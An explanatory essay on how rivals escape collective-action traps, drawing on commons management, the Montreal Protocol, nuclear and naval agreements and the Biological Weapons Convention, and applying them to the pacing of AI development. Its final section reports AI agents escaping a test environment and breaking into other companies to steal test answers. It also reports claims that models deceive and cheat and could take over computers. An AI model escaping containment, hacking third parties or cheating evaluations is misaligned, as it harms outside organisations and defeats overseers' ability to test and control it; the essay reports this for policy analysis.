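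War can weaken citizens' power over a ruler even while it increases the ruler's need for taxes and soldiers. Bosshart and Weigand (2023), in *How Autocracies Form*, study the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, using chance differences in where troops marched to isolate the effect of the fighting. Communities exposed to the war asked the central authorities for help, which loosened the limits on rulers. Larger armies and tax revenues then helped rulers to sideline the early parliaments. A ruler's need for citizens therefore helps to explain good treatment but does not guarantee it.

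### When states no longer need their citizens

If people have often fared badly even when states needed them, they may fare worse once states no longer need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human workers. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any AI rebelling. For example, a government might replace some of its clerks because software is cheaper, then some of its police. As more of its tax revenue came from AI companies instead of wages, it would lose less when schools got worse. Those companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change.

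Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove an especially important check, the ability of troops to refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup, but it collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

The strongest objection is that voters would still have legal control. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet the United States spends about a third of its federal budget on their pensions and health care. They can vote, and politicians fear them. This is good evidence that people can keep their income for decades after the economy stops needing their labour. It is weaker evidence about a whole population, because today's pensioners have working children, workers expect to grow old themselves, and states still rely on human police and soldiers.

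Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in an online reply in January 2025. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align AIs at little extra cost. People with such AIs could ask them whether they were losing power and what to do about it, and could change the law while their votes still counted. But a warning helps only if people can act on it together. Voters who know that automating the army is dangerous may still support it if they believe a rival state will automate its own.

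Legal control could also fail in more than one way. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes two dangers: AI could give a state so much power to watch and control people that it becomes despotic, or the state could lose its legitimacy and become too weak to protect them. Trying to prevent one could make the other more likely, for instance if a government expanded surveillance to keep powerful AI companies in check.

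David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, helped organise the workshop where MacInnes and Patell spoke. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he writes that nobody has proposed an especially plausible path by which human interests survive, and that the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The themes listed in the call for a third workshop, in May 2026, still included how political systems can adapt when they no longer need humans.

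### Firms that sell to one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which property rights are central. Companies automate their management because software decides faster than people, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because human partners slow them down. A mine sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Critch calls the resulting network a "production web". Shareholders grow richer, while regulators struggle to understand what the companies are doing. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

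Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people buy 80 and automated firms buy 20. If people's purchases grow by 2 per cent a year and the firms' by 30 per cent, after ten years people will buy 98 units and the firms 276. People will be better off, but their share of all purchases will have fallen from 80 to 26 per cent, so sellers would have much less reason to care what they want.

But if humans own the robots and the mine, they can demand dividends, replace the software that runs the company or forbid it to pollute their drinking water. Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, objected to Critch that properly aligned AIs would not keep doing something that was killing their owners. On this view, the scenario requires misaligned AI as well as competition.

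The objection is convincing about the final disaster, which almost every owner would want to prevent, but less so about the earlier steps, because owners who insist on human review still risk losing business to those who don't. Ownership also doesn't protect people who depended on wages and own no capital.

### The comparison with oil

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse institutions. A government that can pay its army from oil sales does not need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to educate people or share power with them. Drago and Laine predict that AI will give governments and companies a similar income, and that both will gradually stop investing in people.

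Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Some oil monarchies, such as Kuwait, give citizens generous benefits but little control over the government. The comparison with oil states therefore gives more reason to fear that citizens will lose influence than that they will become poor. Norway's experience suggests that institutions can survive if they are already strong. AI could put them under more strain than oil did, however, because it might replace a country's workers, officials and soldiers, which oil has never done.

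Abundance might also let a state provide for its citizens without falling far behind its rivals. Suppose AI has made two rival economies 100 times as large as today's, and each would grow by 20 per cent a year if it reinvested everything. If one state gives its citizens 30 per cent of output, its growth falls to 14 per cent, and after 20 years its economy is 36 per cent as large as that of a rival that gives its people nothing. If it gives them 1 per cent, which equals everything the country produces today, its economy is still 97 per cent as large. Competition would put little pressure on a government to withdraw such a small share.

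Drago and Laine accept that abundance would cushion people, but argue that greed and competition have no natural stopping point and that nobody should feel secure under an arrangement that gives them no power. A government that can afford to give its citizens 1 per cent can also decide not to. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) accepts that AI might create a world of great wealth and freedom, but examines the unlikely but very serious risk that it concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

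Drago and Laine reject a singleton as the remedy and doubt that better coordination tools will arrive before AI replaces most workers. They propose changing the incentives instead by developing technologies that keep people economically useful and, like iron in the bronze and iron example, make power harder to concentrate.

Dafoe considers this approach important but sees good reasons to doubt that it is feasible. Someone would have to identify two workable lines of technology before the market had chosen between them, then predict the social effects of each. A technology that kept people useful would also have to be competitive. If a company with human staff produced less than a fully automated rival, the technology would need a subsidy or legal protection. For a single country, either would have the same drawback as Bostrom's tax on rented modules.

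## Historical escapes from collective-action traps

A country that protects its workers from automation needs its rivals to protect theirs too. Rivals have sometimes agreed to mutual limits like this, and a few groups have kept such agreements for centuries.

### Fisheries, pastures and canals

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. Each gained by reaching a good spot first, but the contest raised everyone's costs. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) describes the solution they reached after more than ten years of trial and error. Every September, the licensed fishers draw lots for named sites. Each day, every boat moves one site east until January, then one site west until May, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. The fisher whose turn it is will find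 anyone who takes a good site out of turn. The fishers settle their few disputes in the coffeehouse.

Mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan have maintained similar arrangements for much longer. At Törbel in the Alps, any farmer could gain by putting extra cows on the shared summer pasture, but if they all did, they would ruin it. A rule from 1517 lets each citizen send only as many cows as he can feed through the winter. This is easy to check because the villagers already count the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese. The official who enforces the rule keeps half of the fines.

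In the Japanese villages, guards patrolled the commons and could demand cash and sake from anyone who entered before the opening date. One guard caught thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles for their vegetables before that date because they thought the headman had set it too late. They had to donate to the village school.

The best figures on cheating come from the irrigation canals of Castellón in Spain. A farmer there could save a wilting crop by taking water out of turn, at his neighbours' expense. The books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive, and they record 441 and 499 fines, about 200 a year of them for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that roughly 1,000 farmers each had about 25 chances a year to do this, so the recorded rate of theft was

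200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.8 per cent.

Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate was only 3.2 per cent.

The fines were a few pennies at most, far less than a crop was worth. Fines that small would not deter cheating in the game between two AI firms, where a fine has to exceed the gain from cheating, but a thief at Castellón also lost his reputation among people he would need again. At nearby Valencia, where 84 irrigators signed formal rules in 1435, theft is hard because the next farmer in line waits beside the canal for his turn. Ostrom adds that people keep such rules as long as they can see that most others do. Farmers therefore have a reason to watch the canal, since it shows them whether others are keeping the rules.

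Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the lasting systems shared and found none. She settled instead on eight broader features, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
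4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments let the users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within larger ones.

The seventh principle is a caution against assuming that a central authority always solves the problem. When Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised village forests, they hired too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes. Anyone could then use forests that villagers had protected for generations.

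### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Manufacturers once used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A country that gave up CFCs on its own would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every other country. This happened to the United States after it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, because European companies kept making CFCs for spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market.

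In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and new American restrictions began to look likely. The next year DuPont, the largest CFC producer, publicly backed international limits. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and every country has now joined.

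The important breakthroughs in substitutes came after governments had agreed on the cuts, because only then could companies count on a market. Chemists had known of possible substitutes since the 1970s, but DuPont said in 1979 that they would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research, and it soon stopped working on them. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, told Grist (2011) that a common explanation for this success, that substitutes were already available, is wrong.

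Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs earned DuPont little by the 1980s, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and have fewer producers. Parson replies to such accounts that DuPont had supported something like a freeze and protested loudly against the 50 per cent cut. Whatever DuPont's motive, customers could afford the substitutes. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would raise the refrigerator's price by only 3 per cent.

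The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so joining becomes more attractive as membership grows. Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year but costs it $500,000 in lost trade for each member. The country gains by staying out when there are 10 members, but it gains by joining once there are more than 20. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and since 1990 richer countries have helped them pay to do so.

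Each member reports its production and trade, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although production should have ended in 2010. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. But the Environmental Investigation Agency (2025), a campaign group, notes that the episode exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. The detection method is also at risk. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

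The agreement has now lasted 39 years. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). But the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that leaks at current rates could delay recovery by about seven years.

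### Reactors after Three Mile Island

Most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they were hardly rivals in the usual sense. But each could save money on training and maintenance at its nuclear plants, and an accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Such an accident happened in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. More than fifty companies joined, including every one that ran a reactor. The main study of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is aptly titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

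INPO can embarrass a careless company in front of its peers. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly closed meeting where the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. The companies also jointly own an insurer with close ties to INPO, so a poor safety record can become expensive.

Peer pressure had its hardest test at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, and INPO then pressed the owner's board until top executives left. Self-regulation succeeded there only with the backing of a regulator that could shut the plant.

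American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, partly because they break down less often. Output is a better measure of reliability than of safety. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage in time. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements and tougher regulation, and argues that Congress began to undermine that progress in the 1990s.

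### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could barely afford. A country that kept building while the others stopped would have dominated the oceans. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States scrapped or cancelled 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

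The treaty provided no inspectors, but battleships hardly needed inspecting. They took years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats could watch, so rivals had time to start building their own, which was the only penalty for a violation. Smaller violations were easier to hide. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was well over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons.

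Competition also moved to what the treaty left out. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies therefore began to compete in cruisers, until a second treaty in 1930 also limited the American, British and Japanese fleets of smaller ships.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later, ending a pause in the battleship race that had lasted almost fifteen years. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Japan had signed for good reasons. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet, and moderates feared the cost of an arms race. But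 many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and by the 1930s they had more influence than the moderates.

### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members, now nearly 190 countries, to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. A country that cheated could have a weapon that its rivals had given up, and the convention has no inspectors to detect cheating.

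The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once. In 1973, a year after signing it, the country set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *Biological Weapons* that the whole Soviet programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, describes more than forty sites in his memoir *Biohazard*.

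Even a programme of this size was hard for outsiders to prove, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The most important evidence came from a laboratory director, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in April 1992, after almost twenty years of cheating without a formal penalty.

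The convention has done some good, since no country now admits to having germ weapons or defends their use. But Iraq also broke it, and nobody can be sure which other countries have.

### What the lasting agreements shared

| | Shared resources | CFCs | US reactors | Battleships | Germ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | About 100 to 1,000 users in the examples | 25 at first, 198 now | More than 50 companies at first | 5 countries | Nearly 190 countries |
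| Could others see cheating? | Yes, neighbours could | Mostly, from reports and air samples | Yes, inspectors could | Yes for battleships, less so for cruisers | Hardly |
| Substitute | Rarely; people took turns or took less | Yes, developed after the agreement | None needed; plants kept running | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers | Other weapons, including nuclear ones |
| Penalty | Small fines, rising to expulsion | Trade restrictions, loss of aid | Shame, dearer insurance, closure by the regulator | Rivals build too | None in practice |
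| Loss to others if one party fails | Small, unless many follow | Depends on how much it produces | Large for every company | Less security for its rivals | Possibly an epidemic |
| What the strongest party gained | A secure share | A market for expensive substitutes | Protection from careless companies | Equality with Britain and a lead over Japan | Rivals' promise to give up a cheap weapon |
| How long it lasted | Centuries in the oldest cases | Since 1987 | Since 1979 | Almost 15 years | Still in force, but broken from the start |

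The number of parties explains little about which agreements held, since the one with the fewest members collapsed and one with 198 has lasted. The visibility of cheating explains more. Secret cheating stayed rare or small where others could see it before the cheater benefited, but a determined government ignored the agreement where they couldn't.

Visibility did not save the naval treaty, however, because Japan left openly when its leaders no longer liked the terms, and the other members had no way to penalize it for leaving. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would face trade restrictions, and a utility that left INPO would have trouble with its insurer and its regulator. An agreement therefore needs protection against members who leave as well as members who cheat.

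An agreement also has to leave people a tolerable way to get what they wanted. Farmers at Castellón still got water, refrigerators still worked and reactors kept running. In each case that lasted, those best able to wreck the agreement had a good reason to keep it. A group that wants to escape a trap therefore needs early detection of violations, a penalty for leaving, an acceptable alternative, and enough benefit for its most powerful members.

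Five cases can't establish that these conditions are sufficient, or even necessary. Famous successes are a particularly misleading sample. Suppose that 10 out of 100 agreements last, and that all 10 have monitors. If 60 of the failures also had monitors, an agreement with monitors has a 14 per cent chance of lasting, but someone who studied only the successes would think that monitoring always works. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had endured, and called her principles speculative. She also examined failures, and the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* reports that the principles are usually absent from them. Secret cheating can also make a failure look like a success, so anyone who had compiled this table in 1985 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

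### Lessons that researchers have drawn for AI

Many writers on AI draw on these cases, and even more often on nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals modelled on weapons treaties, on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and on bodies that oversee aviation and finance. A common criticism is that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules. Some researchers suggest relying on shared norms, openness and contacts between experts where inspection is impossible. But the Soviet Union publicly endorsed the norm against germ weapons throughout its germ programme, which is a reason not to rely on norms alone.

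In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw on the Biological Weapons Convention and several other security agreements. They conclude that an AI agreement must be able to adapt to new technology and will probably have to give leading AI powers extra influence. They also suggest attracting members by sharing safe applications of AI, much as richer countries used funding to attract poorer ones to the Montreal Protocol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the Biological Weapons Convention to warn about agreements without formal verification.

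The Montreal Protocol's trade rules have a close counterpart in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join an agreement. This incentive would work best on countries that have to import chips. Countries that can make good chips at home have less to lose by staying out, and they are also the kind an agreement most needs.

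For agreements among companies, INPO is the more obvious model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would likewise damage the reputation of every AI company. He therefore sees potential in compulsory catastrophe insurance, with insurers pressing companies to be careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also argues that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because critics object that weapons have central control and clear physical limits that AI lacks.

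But unlike AI companies, the utilities did not compete with one another for customers. If one AI company had a serious accident, a rival might benefit by gaining its customers, unless the public turned against the whole industry. American utilities also had a regulator that could close their plants. Without such a regulator, an AI version of INPO might have as little effect on a careless member as INPO first had on Peach Bottom.

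### Chips can be counted, but software can be copied

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like cows and battleships, because they are hard to hide in large numbers. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each need a kilowatt draws at least 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out three basic tasks: locating the chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that test results are genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and the monitoring of electricity use to the environmental samples its inspectors take.

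Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more dangerous model, just as the same equipment can make vaccines or anthrax. A cryptographic proof could in principle show what a chip had computed without revealing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* roughly estimates that such a proof would take 500,000 times as much computing as the work itself, so proving one second's work would take almost six days. For now, inspectors would probably need some access to the data centres.

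Software is harder to control than any of the things in the five cases. A country that has scrapped a battleship needs years to build another, but a finished AI model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive. No inspector could confirm that every copy was gone, so an agreement can limit the training of new models far more reliably than it can take back existing ones. Running a model for millions of users still takes many chips, which inspectors can count even after a copy has leaked.

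### A faster clock

The fishers of Alanya took more than a decade to perfect their rules. AI changes too quickly for that, and Ostrom lists rapid outside change among the reasons some groups stay trapped. She also found that Swiss villages requiring unanimous votes to change their rules adapted more slowly than others. Any AI agreement that gives each member a veto would share this drawback.

Rapid change makes it hard to decide what to limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, limits the number of computing operations in a training run. Its drafters would prefer to limit what the trained model can do, but operations are relatively easy to define and measure. The naval treaty made a similar compromise when it limited tonnage rather than fighting power, and designers responded by getting more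 fighting power out of each ton. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the treaty began. The limit would have to fall steadily to have the same effect.

Growth in computing power also gives the other parties less time to react. Suppose that a country that cheated at the start of a pause would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. If the computing power it could use doubles every year, it would need only 6 months if it started cheating a year into the pause, and 3 months if it started after two years. Inspections every four months would be frequent enough at first but not after two years.

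Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause. Their cooperation can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from the pause, which takes 18.9 months in Gan's example. Adding matching safety research that each country can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a pause would be more useful for buying time than as a permanent settlement, unless the countries also limited the growth of computing power.

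The gains from cheating could be unusually large as well. CFCs were one product among many for DuPont, which expected to make money from the substitutes. Many AI companies have no other business, and a slower company has no obvious replacement to sell. The nearest equivalent would be an AI system that is just as useful but safer. Parson's account of the CFC negotiations offers some hope, because DuPont said for years that substitutes were impractical and then helped develop them once limits were coming. But this only partly supports a limit on AI, because chemists already knew which compounds to try, while nobody yet knows how to make highly advanced AI safe.

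### Who paid for the escape

Most of these escapes benefited insiders at someone else's expense. Törbel's rules of 1483 barred outsiders from the shared pasture even if they bought land in the village. INPO's rankings are confidential, so people who live near a badly run plant can't see them. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the naval treaty ended the race at a point that favoured the American navy, with a 10 to 6 advantage over Japan. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew how small a share Japan would accept.

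The Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of an agreement that had some of the effects of a cartel. When governments order the few companies that make a product to make less of it, the price rises. The US Environmental Protection Agency warned that CFC producers could earn billions of dollars this way, on top of their profits from the substitutes. These cartel-like effects are a reason to watch who profits, but they didn't justify continuing to make CFCs, because the ozone layer still benefited from the agreement.

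Governments can address this. From 1990 the United States taxed CFCs, which took back part of the producers' windfall and gave customers a further reason to switch. The fund for poorer countries gave those with the least say in the original agreement a reason to join it. Compensation does not always work. The United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, in return for Japan accepting a smaller navy, but many Japanese officers still resented the ratio. An AI agreement that locked in today's ranking of companies or countries would give those at the bottom a similar reason to leave as soon as they thought they could catch up.

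## The 2026 attempt by rival AI companies to slow down together

In 2026, employees and chief executives of competing AI companies said publicly that they were in a race none of them could safely slow alone. By early December their companies had agreed to more outside checks, but not to any common limit on the speed of development.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

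A week later, employees of these four companies and others published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, not that any company slow down yet.

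John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This can matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms facing a moderate hazard may race or pace depending on what they expect each other to do. But most employees don't set their company's budget, so their signatures give less assurance than a promise from the company would.

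Early in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both his employer and OpenAI of racing to build AI they might not be able to control. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's objection to a pause on the day Coxon announced his departure: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

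On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had proposed compulsory outside testing and letting the government block dangerous models, but had advised against designing stricter rules too early. He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

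He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these faults. His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company and check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
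3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Only the first step bound Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also said development needed to slow down. On 14 September, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) already described a growing movement among the heads of rival companies.

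President Trump was less enthusiastic about restraint. In May he had called off the signing of an order on voluntary reviews of new models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026), though he later signed a version. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

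### What each company promised

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The table combines the promises about evaluators with the dates from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise | Who made it | When | Who would check |
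|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic; Altman said OpenAI would follow | Anthropic's had begun work by November | The evaluators |
| An internal safety team and an external auditor | All six | By 31 December 2026 | The team and the auditor |
| A published timetable for technical safety controls | All six | By 31 December 2026 | Anyone who reads it |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | All six | By 31 January 2027 | The company's team, auditor and board |
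| A meeting of independent board members to review compliance | All six, as an aim | By 31 January 2027 | The board members |
| A common limit on the speed of development | Nobody | No date | Nobody |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They respond to the summer's break-ins, but a company could meet every deadline while developing AI faster than before.

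The checks also depend heavily on the companies. Each hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Executives can also overrule internal teams. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

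The government could still make the promises compulsory. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. But the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

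### China and the companies outside the Accord

No Chinese company signed the Accord. The most concrete measure involving China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up in September. It could help stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Bessent's objection is strongest against a complete pause, which Amodei also rejects. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies continue at full speed. If the Americans stop, their lead disappears in eight months. If they slow to half speed, it lasts 16 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 32. Pacing therefore uses up a lead gradually, and the government could decide how much of it to give up for safety. The calculation is less reassuring if the lead is only two or three months, or if Chinese companies speed up.

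Amodei would also preserve the lead through export controls on chips. He ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A joint system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. But missiles were easier to count than software improvements, so the treaties are a better guide to why rivals might agree to a limit than to how they could enforce it.

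Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord either. Microsoft is under some government oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May to let American officials test new models before release. But those tests don't slow the research that leads to a model. If the six signatories agreed to slow down, companies outside the agreement could use the time to catch up.

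### The case against joint pacing

One objection is that the plan would protect the companies already in front. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. He also promises that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a challenger might fear that this would preserve the leaders' advantage. Compliance costs could also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $10 million annual audit bill would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

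Amodei's June proposal would reduce this burden by applying only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would exempt most small companies. The design of a speed limit matters even more. If every company had to slow by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead. If the limit applied only above a certain level of capability, companies below that level could catch up at full speed. This would protect incumbents much less, but it would also bring more companies to the dangerous level.

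Other critics say nothing stops companies that want to slow down from doing so. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI, which tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards no government yet requires, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

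The companies' main answer is that a careful firm would fall behind reckless ones. That is a fair reason for a company not to stop alone for years, but a poor reason to oppose an audit law, which would bind its rivals too. Schulman signed the July statement, but he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. He argues that its race to the top pushes rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful, that Anthropic could also influence them from second place, and that its own standards are still far too low. But he supports much of the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, leave states free to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

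The remaining objection is that rivals who agree to delay better products, even for safety, may be violating American competition law by restricting what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A court could apply the same reasoning to a private agreement to slow AI.

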